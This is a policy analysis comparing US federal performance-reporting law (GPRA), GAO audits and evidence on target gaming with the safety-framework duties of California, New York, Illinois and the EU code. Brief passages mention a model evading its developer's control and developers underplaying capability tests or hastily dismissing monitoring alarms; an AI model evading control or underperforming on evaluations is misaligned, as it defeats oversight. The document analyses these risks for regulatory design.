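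Many answers were also hard to verify. Companies often did not distinguish between measures already in place and those they were planning or trying out, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could answer such a question truthfully every year without showing whether its work had improved.

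Bogen and colleagues propose keeping some open questions while adding structured ones, quantitative measures and a minimum level of detail. They also want companies to state which parts of a report were independently audited. These changes would make reports more useful but could put off participants, especially small firms. Participants in an earlier University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report.

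## What happened after repeated misses

From January 2011 to December 2024, GPRA required steps beyond an explanation when an agency missed goals one, two or three years in a row. The last step could end with OMB proposing to close a program. There is little sign that OMB ever used these steps. In December 2024, Congress replaced them with a yearly review that agencies conduct themselves.

### The steps in force from 2011 to 2024

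Each fiscal year, OMB had to decide whether each agency had met the goals in its performance plan. It then had to report the unmet goals to the agency's head, one committee in each house of Congress, and GAO. Before the repeal, the U.S. Code made every later step depend on OMB's decision rather than the agency's. An agency therefore could not avoid those steps by marking a missed goal as met, which the Department of Agriculture had done in its report for fiscal 2001.

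If an agency missed goals in one year, its head had to send OMB an improvement plan with measurable milestones for each unmet goal and name a senior official to oversee the work.

If an agency missed its goals two years in a row, its head had to tell Congress what the administration would do about it, including any changes it wanted in the law. If the agency and OMB thought more money would help, the agency also had to say how much it would add. It first had to use funds it could already move between accounts. If those weren't enough, it had to ask Congress for wider powers to move money.

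After three years, OMB's director had 60 days to send Congress recommendations. These had to include proposals for renewing the program's legal authority, changes in the law to help it meet its goals, and either planned executive action or a proposal in the president's budget to cut or end the program. OMB could propose ending a program but did not have to, and Congress would still have decided whether to end it.

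If these steps still applied and the agency in the veterans example missed its target in fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, its report on the third year would be due by February 27, 2030. If OMB made its decision that day, Congress would receive the recommendations by April 28, about two years and seven months after the first missed year ended. That is slow, but three misses in a row are better evidence that the program needs to change than one bad count, which might reflect an error in the data or a rise in rents.

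The timing of the extra money made less sense. The agency would report its second miss in February 2029, five months into the third year. It would then have at most seven months to use any new money to reduce homelessness before the year ended and OMB judged the program again.

The steps also applied even to small misses. A department with as many targets as Health and Human Services might have had to submit hundreds of improvement plans to OMB in a single year. The law did not make clear whether an agency had to miss the same goal each year for the steps to apply. An agency that replaced a goal after two misses could have argued that the count started again.

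### Whether OMB ever acted

There seems to be no public record of OMB reporting on unmet goals or proposing to end a program because it missed its goals for three years. The Congressional Research Service described the steps in February 2012, but no program could have missed three years of goals under the new law by then. GAO's June 2026 audit of the system that replaced the steps does not mention them.

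OMB may have followed the law without leaving a public record. It did not have to publish its report, and agencies sent their improvement plans only to OMB. Presidents also propose ending programs for many reasons, so a proposal that followed three years of missed goals might not have stood out. But GAO was one of the four recipients of the yearly report, and it repeatedly reviewed the 2010 rewrite. If the reports had arrived regularly, there would probably be some record of them.

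OMB also neglected other duties under the same law, which makes it more plausible that OMB neglected this one. The 2010 rewrite created a yearly process to identify outdated or duplicative reports to Congress, so that Congress could stop requiring them. According to Federal Times' *OMB caught not following reports reporting requirements* (2017), GAO found that OMB and agencies had not fully carried out this process, even though it could have saved them work.

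OMB has also been slow to set goals for itself. In 2013, GAO recommended that OMB track how well Performance.gov was working and set targets where appropriate, such as for user satisfaction. By June 2026, OMB had adopted a tool that would let it set such targets, but GAO did not yet consider the recommendation fully addressed.

### The repeal and what replaced the steps

Congress repealed the steps in one line of the *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024*, which became law on December 23 of that year. The Congressional Record (2024) shows that the Senate had passed an earlier version, which also contained the repeal, in February by unanimous consent and without debate. Three members spoke in the House debate on December 4, all in favor of the bill, and none mentioned the repeal. The House passed the bill the next day by 389 votes to 6.

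The bill's supporters did explain what they wanted from its other provisions. Representative Tim Burchett said agencies should have to track their progress and plan for risks, because setting a goal was not enough. Representative Jamie Raskin wanted to write OMB's existing practice of regular reviews into law and give the public better data. Representative William Timmons expected the bill to help the incoming Trump administration find waste, fraud and abuse. The office of Senator Gary Peters, who wrote the bill, likewise promised more transparency and accountability in *Senate Passes Peters Bipartisan Bill to Bolster Transparency and Accountability* and did not mention the repeal.

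It is odd that a law promoted as strengthening accountability removed the steps meant to follow repeated failure. The simplest explanation, though only a guess, is that the steps had fallen out of use and repealing them just tidied the statute. The same law also repealed provisions for pilot projects from the 1990s. No reason was given in the debate, but there may be one in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2023* (2023), since committees usually explain such changes in the report that accompanies a bill.

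Under the new law, an agency's head and chief operating officer must review every goal and objective in its strategic plan at least once a year, together with the official responsible for each. They must assess recent progress, the chance of success, any risks, and whether programs and regulations are contributing as planned. They must decide whether they need better evidence and identify ways to improve where goals are at greatest risk. The agency then summarises the findings in its annual performance report.

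OMB had asked agencies for similar reviews in guidance since 2012, and agencies began them in 2014. GAO found in earlier work that the reviews helped leaders focus on the objectives that most needed attention. The reviews can also reveal problems before the year ends. In the veterans example, a review in spring 2027 might have shown that three cities were opening their rent-support offices late, while there was still time to help them. The old steps would have started only after the agency had missed its target.

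But the new review puts less pressure on an agency that keeps failing. It covers the broad aims in the strategic plan, not each yearly target, although agencies must still explain every missed target in writing. The agency also assesses itself, and even if a goal is among those at greatest risk for five years in a row, the law requires only another review.

The act also made some smaller changes. Each cross-agency goal now needs at least two leaders, one from the president's executive office and one from an agency that contributes to the goal. OMB must also publish final results when a set of these goals ends. The Senate's version would also have required any agency whose performance officer was not a career civil servant to have a deputy who was. This might have given the reviews some continuity when administrations changed, but the final law left it out.

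### The first audit of the new reviews

Congress gave GAO 18 months to report on how well the act was working, and GAO published its audit on June 23, 2026, the last day allowed. GAO divided the rules for the yearly reviews into 15 requirements and compared these with OMB's guidance and the written procedures of four agencies. It also checked whether each agency had held a review in 2025.

| Organisation | Requirements its documents fully covered | Review in 2025 | Reason for not holding one |
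|---|---|---|---|
| OMB (guidance for all agencies) | 10 of 15 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Department of Homeland Security | 12 of 15 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Treasury | 13 of 15 | No | Was preparing its next strategic plan |
| General Services Administration | No detailed procedures | No | OMB had told it not to |
| State Department | No procedures for future reviews | No | Was restructuring |

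None of the four agencies fully met the new requirements. Treasury had the most complete procedures but held no review that year, so good written procedures did not guarantee that an agency would act on them. Only Homeland Security held a review. It was continuing an old practice rather than responding to the new law, since it had started preparing the review before the act became law and finished it before OMB updated its guidance.

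Treasury and State both argued that they had done other useful work. Treasury had consulted roughly 80 leaders across the department about its strengths, weaknesses and emerging issues, and State had reviewed its contracts and foreign aid. This work may well have improved decisions, but it did not give Congress and the public the yearly assessment of each strategic goal that the law requires.

Officials at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, told GAO that OMB had instructed them in July 2025 not to hold a review. They provided no document to support this, GAO could not verify it with OMB, and the other three agencies did not report any such instruction. This was the most troubling reason an agency gave because, if the account is right, OMB told an agency to skip a review that the law required.

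The audit covered only four agencies in the first year of a new administration, when agencies were replacing their strategic plans. Later years may go better. Treasury and the General Services Administration planned to hold reviews in spring 2026, though State still had no date in June. But GAO chose the four from 13 agencies it had studied before, partly because of their experience with this kind of review, so agencies with less experience may be doing worse.

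Four of the five gaps in OMB's guidance concerned who should take part, such as an agency's data and evaluation officers or people outside the agency who contribute to a goal. The fifth affects what the public learns, because OMB lets agencies leave out the results for old goals that don't fit a new administration's priorities. GAO considers this contrary to the law, which requires every annual report to include a summary of the review. OMB's guidance has contained similar exceptions since 2017.

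A new president may have good reasons to drop a predecessor's goals, but the public should still learn how those goals turned out. Likewise, if an AI developer replaced its safety framework and then reported only on the new version, the public wouldn't learn whether the developer had met its earlier goals.

GAO sent OMB questions in December 2025 and March 2026, and had received no answers by June. One question was about cross-agency goals, which OMB had to publish with the president's budget. In December 2025, OMB released an agenda with eight goals and 30 objectives, and said the agenda satisfied the law. But when the budget came out in April, two months late, OMB did not identify which of these were the cross-agency goals or explain how it would carry them out. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations, while OMB did not comment.

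### When the overseer does not do its part

GAO's longer record is more favorable. By July 2025, GAO had closed 96 of the 114 recommendations it had made since the 2010 rewrite, or 84%. Ten years earlier, it had reported that OMB and agencies had yet to carry out about 80% of the 69 recommendations it had made by then. Repeated outside reviews can evidently get results, although the results may take a decade.

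Agencies have fully carried out 96% of the recommendations made to them, while OMB has fully carried out 43 of its 61 (70%). OMB may have had harder tasks. Eleven of its 18 open recommendations concern a complete inventory of federal programs, which requires cooperation from the whole government.

GAO can also close a recommendation before the work is finished. It had urged OMB to publish final results for each set of cross-agency goals. In April 2025, it closed that recommendation as implemented because Congress had just required such reporting by law, not because OMB had published the results.

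The old steps for missed goals were especially vulnerable to inaction by OMB. If OMB never decided that an agency had missed a goal, the agency owed no improvement plan, and Congress received neither the second-year statement nor the third-year proposals. OMB also had a reason to hold back. Its core mission, according to its website as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is to serve the president, and a report on unmet goals would have given Congress a list of the president's failures. GAO could criticise OMB for not reporting but had no power to make it act.

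Congress could have made the steps depend less on OMB by tying them to the figures agencies publish. In the veterans example, the agency would then have had to write to Congress after reporting counts above 30,000 twice in a row, without waiting for OMB. OMB or an auditor would still have had to correct agencies that wrongly claimed success. Congress could also have required OMB to publish its decisions by a fixed date, even when it found no missed goals, so that everyone could see when OMB had not made a decision.

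The same problem could arise at an AI company if its board, its auditor or a regulator must declare a miss before anything else happens. An automatic trigger would avoid this, but only for commitments that outsiders can check, such as a date for publishing a report. Someone would still have to judge whether safeguards were adequate, and should have to publish the decision and the reasons for it.

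### Yearly steps for models that last months

A three-year process would be far too slow if it followed individual AI models. A regulator that judged OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, once a year from early 2027 would reach the third step in 2029, long after newer models had replaced it.

The steps would work better if a regulator counted misses of the same commitment by model release rather than by year. OpenAI's promise of risk tiers applies to every release, and Forlini reported that the tiers were missing from three system cards between June and September 2026. OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law. Those omissions would be one miss if counted by year, but counting by release would have taken OpenAI to the third step in about three months. The rule would have to define a release in advance, and a fair one might count the first two system cards as one because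 they covered a preview and the full release of GPT-5.6.

If a regulator counted misses only at releases, companies could also delay the next step by releasing models less often or keeping them for internal use. The regulator could prevent this by checking each commitment at every release and at least once a quarter.

Some failures are too serious for a gradual response. A company that publishes a report late can reasonably get a second chance. But a company that finds that its model can help people make biological weapons, and that the safeguards do not work, should have to stop then, not after two more failures. OpenAI recognised this in its promise to halt development at the Critical level. Gradual steps therefore suit reporting duties and research goals better than they suit the main protections against severe harm.

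For those lesser goals, the second of GPRA's old steps is worth adapting. A company that missed the same safety research goal twice could be required to state how much more staff time and computing power it would provide, or explain why more would not help. That would have been a useful question to ask OpenAI about the computing power it pledged to its Superalignment team. The third step is harder to copy. A company can choose to withdraw a model or abandon a project, but an outside body would need legal powers to force it to, and legal powers over AI developers more often allow for fines.

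Developers could also borrow from the review that replaced the steps by naming the goals they are most likely to miss, while there is still time to act. A yearly review would be too infrequent, but Anthropic could use each Risk Report to update the confidence levels it gave for several Roadmap goals and explain any drops.

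## Whether goal reporting changed how agencies behave

GPRA led agencies to measure much more of what they do. There is less evidence that managers used the figures, and less still that public services improved as a result. Penalties for missed targets in some other public services had clearer effects, but some staff responded by improving the figures instead of the service.

### More measures, but little more use

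GAO has surveyed random samples of federal managers since 1997, when the act took effect across the government. *Results-Oriented Government* (2004), GAO's review of the act's first ten years, found that more managers had performance measures for their programs in 2003 than in 1997. Those with measures also reported having more of all five types GAO asked about, particularly outcome measures. Before the act, in 1992, GAO had found that many agencies collected figures on single programs, but few had figures on results that they could use to guide the whole agency. Congress passed other management laws in the 1990s, so GPRA may not be the only cause of the increase, but it was the law that required these measures.

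Managers did not make much more use of performance information, though. Evidence from 2003 was mixed. GAO found that managers' reported use of the information generally did not improve between 2007 and 2013, or by 2017. The share who used it to cut duplicated work fell from an estimated 44% in 2013 to 33% in 2017. Summarizing 20 years of GAO reports, the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), which studies public management, noted that only about a third of managers used performance information to any great extent.

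The quarterly reviews of priority goals, which the 2010 rewrite introduced, look more promising. Managers who knew these reviews well said their agencies used them to make progress. Nearly all of the 22 agencies that held the reviews in person told GAO that the reviews helped, although the agencies were judging their own meetings.

*Performance Management Routines That Work?* (Moynihan and Kroll, 2016) reanalysed GAO's survey data and found that three parts of the 2010 act were associated with greater use of data: goals that cut across agencies, a small number of priority goals within each agency, and the quarterly reviews.

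In Government Executive's *Ten Years On, How Has the Federal Performance System Performed?* (2021), Moynihan explains why the meetings required by the 2010 act might work better than earlier reforms. The original GPRA and the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the Bush administration's OMB used to rate programs, both required agencies to report, and agencies did little beyond supplying the data. The 2010 act made managers meet to discuss the figures. *Tools of Control?* (Kroll and Moynihan, 2021), a later study of four surveys from 2000 to 2017, again found that the 2010 act was associated with more purposeful use of data. It also found that PART had suffered from partisan implementation.

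GAO's flat averages and these more hopeful findings can both be right, because GAO averaged across all managers while Moynihan and Kroll compared managers by their exposure to the new routines. Suppose 40% of managers outside quarterly reviews use data regularly, and 60% of those in the reviews do. If one manager in five takes part in a review, the overall figure rises only from 40% to 44% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60), which a survey could easily miss.

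Still, these correlations do not show that the reviews caused managers to use data. Managers who already liked working with figures may have been more likely to join a review, or to notice that their agency held one. A capable agency head might run good reviews and separately encourage staff to use data. The same people answered both sets of questions, so anyone who wanted to sound well organised could have exaggerated on both.

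A better test would follow the same managers before and after reviews start or stop. Such a test was possible in 2017, when OMB removed the priority status of the previous administration's goals, according to GAO. The quarterly reviews then stopped until agencies published new goals. If managers had used data less during that gap and more afterwards, this would have been stronger evidence than any single survey that the reviews increased data use.

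### Whether services improved

In the 2003 survey, 23% of managers agreed at least moderately that GPRA had improved their agency's ability to deliver results to the public. This figure reflects only managers' opinions, and managers in GAO's focus groups had trouble saying which of their results were due to the act.

According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the government credits performance management with successes such as lower crime on Indian reservations and the near-elimination of chronic homelessness among veterans. But an agency that makes something a priority may also give it more money and better staff, so these cases can't show how much the targets themselves contributed.

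*The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) is a meta-analysis of how performance management affected results in areas such as policing, health care and social services. It statistically combines 2,188 estimates of the effect from 49 studies, the only suitable ones among the 24,737 records Gerrish found in his search.

The average effect was positive but small. It was two to three times as large where organisations followed what Gerrish counted as good practice, such as training staff, having leaders' support, making the system voluntary and tying it to the organisation's mission. The policy area mattered less than how the organisation ran the system. Gerrish concluded that managing performance might improve it, even though measuring it alone may not.

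His findings fit the federal surveys well, since the quarterly reviews are a way of using the figures to manage, but they don't test GPRA directly. The studies came out between 1988 and 2014, and colleagues whom the IBM Center consulted pointed out that the research predated the 2010 act's effects. The 2,188 estimates also come from 49 studies, an average of about 45 each, so they amount to far fewer than 2,188 independent tests. The result for voluntary systems needs particular care, because organisations that volunteer may already be keen to improve.

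### Publicity as a penalty

GPRA relies partly on the idea that agencies will try harder if the public can see their results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin that supports this idea. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues produced a report that ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, and publicised it widely. Managers at a second group of hospitals received a report privately, and a third group received no report.

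The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They did not lose patients to rivals, and their managers had not expected them to. Managers of low-scoring hospitals acted because they feared for their hospitals' reputations.

Hibbard's team proposed that, to have this effect, a reporting system must rank organisations, reach a wide audience, be easy for the public to understand, and be followed by later reports that show who has improved. GPRA provides for yearly reports on public websites, but it does not rank agencies, and few people read hundreds of targets. The Mercatus scorecards ranked only the agencies' reports.

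### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

A reporting system that can damage reputations also gives people a reason to game it. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, define gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point", or letting performance slip where no target applies. They describe three forms that were common in Soviet industry:

- Managers held back output so that planners would not raise next year's target. A wise factory director, in one historian's phrase, fulfilled the plan by 105% but never by 125%.
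- Performance crowded around the target, because units that were doing better had no reason to stay ahead.
- Factories neglected whatever the plan did not measure, especially quality.

England's ambulance services show how gaming works. From 1996, they had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. They had until March 2001 to meet it, but only 3 of 32 did so in 2000–01.

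In 2002, the government made this a key target in its "star ratings", which gave each service a public score from zero to three. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time received no stars. Officials publicly named it as failing, and its chief executive could lose their job. The threat was credible because six of the twelve hospitals with zero stars in 2001 had lost their chief executives.

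| Standard for response times | Role in star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2003–04 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

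By 2004–05, 26 of the 31 ambulance services met the eight-minute target for category A calls. Services improved most where a low score would have lowered their star rating, and hardly at all on the standard that did not affect it.

A second comparison is with Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, which adopted the same target at different times but without star ratings. On average, each reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Wales responded to its misses by lowering the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and missed those targets too. Spending does not seem to explain the difference, because the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England and did worse.

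Some of England's improvement was false, however. Under the target, an ambulance that took 8 minutes and 20 seconds counted as a failure, just like one that took 15 minutes. A service could turn the first call into a success just by taking 20 seconds off the recorded time, whereas arriving sooner might require more crews or vehicles.

The health inspectorate found signs of such changes in about a third of services. Normally, the number of responses falls gradually from one minute to the next. In these services it dropped sharply just after eight minutes, and in the worst cases it spiked at exactly eight. Where a drop looked suspicious, inspectors used the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should fall in the next minute, then compared the prediction with the record. If they predicted 90 calls and the record showed 40, for example, staff had probably moved about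 50 to eight minutes or less.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew. Bevan and Hamblin were more confident three years later, citing the inspectorate's estimate that even the most dramatic corrections added at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. But that estimate covers only corrected times, and services also decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A. The share they put there ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. It seems likely that ambulances arrived sooner, but by less than the official figures indicate.

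Publicly exposing the practice did not end it either. A 2006 audit found that 6 of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. The Wiltshire service had altered nearly 600 category A times up to three years after inspectors identified it as one of the worst offenders.

Gaming a target can harm people even when every reported figure is accurate. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

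### Job training and the day of counting

US job-training centres used a different easy method, choosing when to count their trainees. In *An empirical investigation of gaming responses to explicit performance incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied centres that trained disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act. The centres could earn financial awards based partly on how many trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the program. A centre could control that day to some extent, because it could keep people enrolled for up to 90 days after their training ended.

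Suppose that 100 people finish training at a centre that needs a 65% employment rate to earn its award, and 58 of them have jobs. The centre counts those 58 at once, before any of them can lose their jobs, and keeps the other 42 enrolled. Over the next 90 days, ten of the 42 find work, and the centre counts each of them on the day they start. It counts the remaining 32 as unemployed at the deadline. The centre reports 68% and earns the award. It would have reported 58% for the same training if it had counted everyone when training ended.

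The centre could also keep some jobless trainees from lowering next year's figure by counting them before the current year ended. With 68 successes out of 100, it could count four more jobless trainees and still be above the target, at 65.4% (68 ÷ 104). A centre that was sure to miss its target had even more reason to do this, since further failures would have no further consequences for it that year.

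Shuffling dates made the centres' statistics misleading, and Courty and Marschke found that it also harmed the program's true goal. Federal officials changed the measures as they learned about such tactics, and local managers then found ways to game the new ones.

Gaming does not always do much damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programs that moved from partly to fully results-based pay. Providers selected easier clients and gamed the system in other ways, but this had little effect on outcomes. Fully results-based pay, which was tied to job placements, appeared to get more of the readily employable clients into jobs, though it did not make their jobs last longer.

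### What to expect from AI safety targets

No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist, so any prediction has to rely on these older cases. Companies may respond differently from hospitals and agencies, but their incentives are similar enough to suggest which responses to watch for.

If there is no penalty for missing AI safety targets, developers will probably measure and publish more, as federal agencies did, but may not change their decisions. The figures are more likely to affect decisions if senior staff regularly discuss a few important goals and can act on what they learn. Companies may also loosen targets they keep missing, as Wales did.

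Bad publicity could add some pressure if outsiders can compare companies and see whether each one improves. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments let outsiders compare companies, but a single set of scores can't show improvement. There are also few developers to compare. The Public Policy Institute for Wales' *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, a review of evidence from public services, concludes that measures imposed on a whole field seem to work best when there are enough similar organisations to compete with and learn from one another.

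The public may also misread the results. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes an experiment in which Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew showed 1,784 Danes figures on complications at two hospitals. Respondents answered correctly when the hospitals were labelled A and B. When the labels were "public" and "private", they tended to conclude that the public hospital did worse, even when the figures showed the opposite. People with strong opinions about an AI company might misread its safety results in the same way.

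If missing a target leads to a fine or a delayed release, companies will probably improve their reported results on what the target covers, while other safety work may stay the same or get worse. Some of the reported improvement will be false if companies can easily make their results look better than they are. For example, a company that must add expensive safeguards once a model scores 40% on a test could stop trying to bring out the model's abilities when it reaches 38%.

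OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious monitoring alarm could invite the same behaviour as the ambulance target. If a regulator fined the company each time an activity continued beyond the limit without a decision, the company could avoid fines honestly by investigating quickly or pausing the work, but it would be easier to mark a doubtful alarm as false in the 29th minute. An auditor could look for a cluster of dismissals just before the deadline and reinvestigate a sample of them.

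That check would need the company's full records. Inspectors could detect altered ambulance times because each service answered many calls, but a developer may publish only one score for a test. As general remedies, Bevan and Hood suggest audits of the underlying data, in-person visits, and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check. An AI regulator could publish its methods in advance but choose the test tasks at random and reveal them only afterwards. It could also penalise false reports more heavily than missed targets, so companies gain less by hiding a miss.

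Measuring the outcome a target is meant to improve would also help. Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking whether more patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve but this does not, the reported times may be unreliable. For an AI company's filters, the equivalent might be how often outside testers get past them.

None of this would eliminate gaming. But Bevan and Hamblin argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, managers will probably not take it seriously either. On that view, regulators should plan for gaming from the start rather than avoid penalties because of it. The English case supports this view, since the government knew of problems with ambulance data in 2002 and still did too little about them.

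### The case for imperfect reporting

Defenders of goal reporting argue that even a flawed system teaches organisations to measure. Moynihan, who once thought the federal system's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, now makes this argument. He was responding to Russell Vought, the OMB director who removed OMB's oversight role and agencies' reporting requirements in the last days of the first Trump administration. Vought argued that collecting the data was too burdensome and that the public was not interested.

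Moynihan agrees that few people read performance websites, but points out that the public cares a great deal when a service such as the mail gets worse. He also cites a 2016 World Bank study of several countries, which found that governments often launched performance systems with great ambitions, measured too much, gave up in disappointment, and imposed a nearly identical system a few years later. The systems that succeeded, including the American one, kept the same framework and improved it over time, so employees could not just wait for the next administration to abolish it.

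The federal record offers some evidence of this learning. The share of managers who said that certain obstacles hindered measurement had fallen significantly by 2003. PART was a response to GPRA's weaknesses, and the 2010 act adopted parts of the Bush administration's approach and added the quarterly reviews. Congress could hardly have asked managers to discuss outcome data every quarter before agencies had spent years learning to collect it.

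The argument is a weaker reason to be patient with AI developers. Seventeen years passed between the original act and the rewrite that Moynihan credits with getting managers to use the data. AI companies release new models every few months. They could also start with a few goals and regular reviews instead of repeating the agencies' early mistakes.

Moynihan also reports that countries that kept their systems came to see them mainly as tools for internal management. If so, a company could get much of the benefit without publishing anything. But the Wisconsin hospitals that received their results privately did less to improve than those whose results appeared in the newspaper.

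## What AI laws and bills already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice with many of the same duties. GPRA requires agencies to set dated targets, but none of these four requires developers to set them for safety. Of the four, only Illinois and the EU code require an explanation each time a developer departs from its framework. In Illinois an auditor writes the explanation, and under the EU code the developer does not have to publish it.

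### How state laws turn frameworks into duties

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

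Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

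The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models. California lets the developer decide the content and only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company could comply by setting a capability threshold that no model will reach for years.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new version, which repeats most of the wording of California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is somewhat stricter because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.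 An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the act, and large developers will share the cost.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws. In the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

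In all three states, a developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law and can be fined. GPRA has no fine for missed goals, but it requires agencies to make their goals measurable, which the state laws do not require of developers. Suppose one developer promises to investigate serious alarms within 30 minutes and another promises to investigate them promptly. If both take 40 minutes, the first has broken its framework and the second probably has not, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first to remove the 30-minute limit.

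The state laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether that includes a separate list of dated goals, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. If a court decided that it did, missing a goal on the list could lead to a fine, and other developers would have a reason not to publish such lists. A legislature could avoid this by fining a company for failing to report on a research goal, but not for failing to reach it.

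### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk". Companies may meet those duties by following the code of practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, something definite to check, but it does not prove that a company has complied with the act.

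The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific than the state laws. For the main risks, a developer must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and build in a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to reveal what a model can do. The developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

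For each risk with tiers, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give its assumptions. A company might write, for example, that it sees a 60% chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks by the middle of 2027. This is a forecast rather than a target, so the company would not have failed if the model arrived early or late. But the company could use the forecast to set a target, such as having the safeguards for that tier working by March 2027.

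### Six questions

The rules already adopted compare with GPRA as follows.

| Rule | Goals with targets? | Results on a schedule? | Reasons for each miss? | Reasons for changes? | Outside check? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRA | Yes, every year | Yes, within 150 days of the year's end | Yes, in public | Not for a yearly target | Not before publication; GAO and inspectors general may audit | None |
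| California | No, only capability thresholds | At each release; confidential summaries on internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes, within 30 days | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | No, only capability thresholds | As in California | No, but the state office may consider new reporting rules | Yes, within 30 days | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
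| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | No, only capability thresholds | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | Yes, if material; the auditor explains them | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU code | No, but measurable risk tiers and forecasts | Before release, then normally every six months for the most capable models | Yes, at least yearly; no duty to publish | Yes, for every update | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |

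In the three states, a developer has to publish results when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that released nothing for a year would not have to publish any results, even if it was training and using much more capable models internally.

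In the meantime, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses any alternative schedule and informs the state, while in New York the state office must agree to it. The public cannot read these summaries, which are exempt from public-records laws.

The list of steps a developer took to follow its framework is the closest thing to a compliance report that California and New York require. Neither state's law requires the developer to list the steps it failed to take. Leaving out an important missed step might still violate the separate ban on materially misleading statements, but an attorney general would then have to show that the omission misled people, which is harder than pointing to a blank in a required form.

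The EU code requires much fuller reports, but they go to the AI Office. Each report must explain in detail why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is one of the code's best ideas, because the developer has to write down in advance what would show that its judgment was wrong. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can look at the model's answers as well as its score.

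A developer must publish only a summarised version of its framework and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information from what it publishes.

### Explaining a departure

A company that follows the EU code must assess its own framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has become or will become materially weaker. According to Samwald and colleagues, the assessment must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last one. If these create a risk of further non-adherence, the company must also make a plan to remedy it.

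Like GPRA, the code requires a list of failures and a reason for each. GPRA also requires an agency to give plans and schedules for every missed goal, while the code requires a plan only where the problem might recur and does not mention a date. The code is stricter about timing in one respect, since a serious incident can bring the assessment forward.

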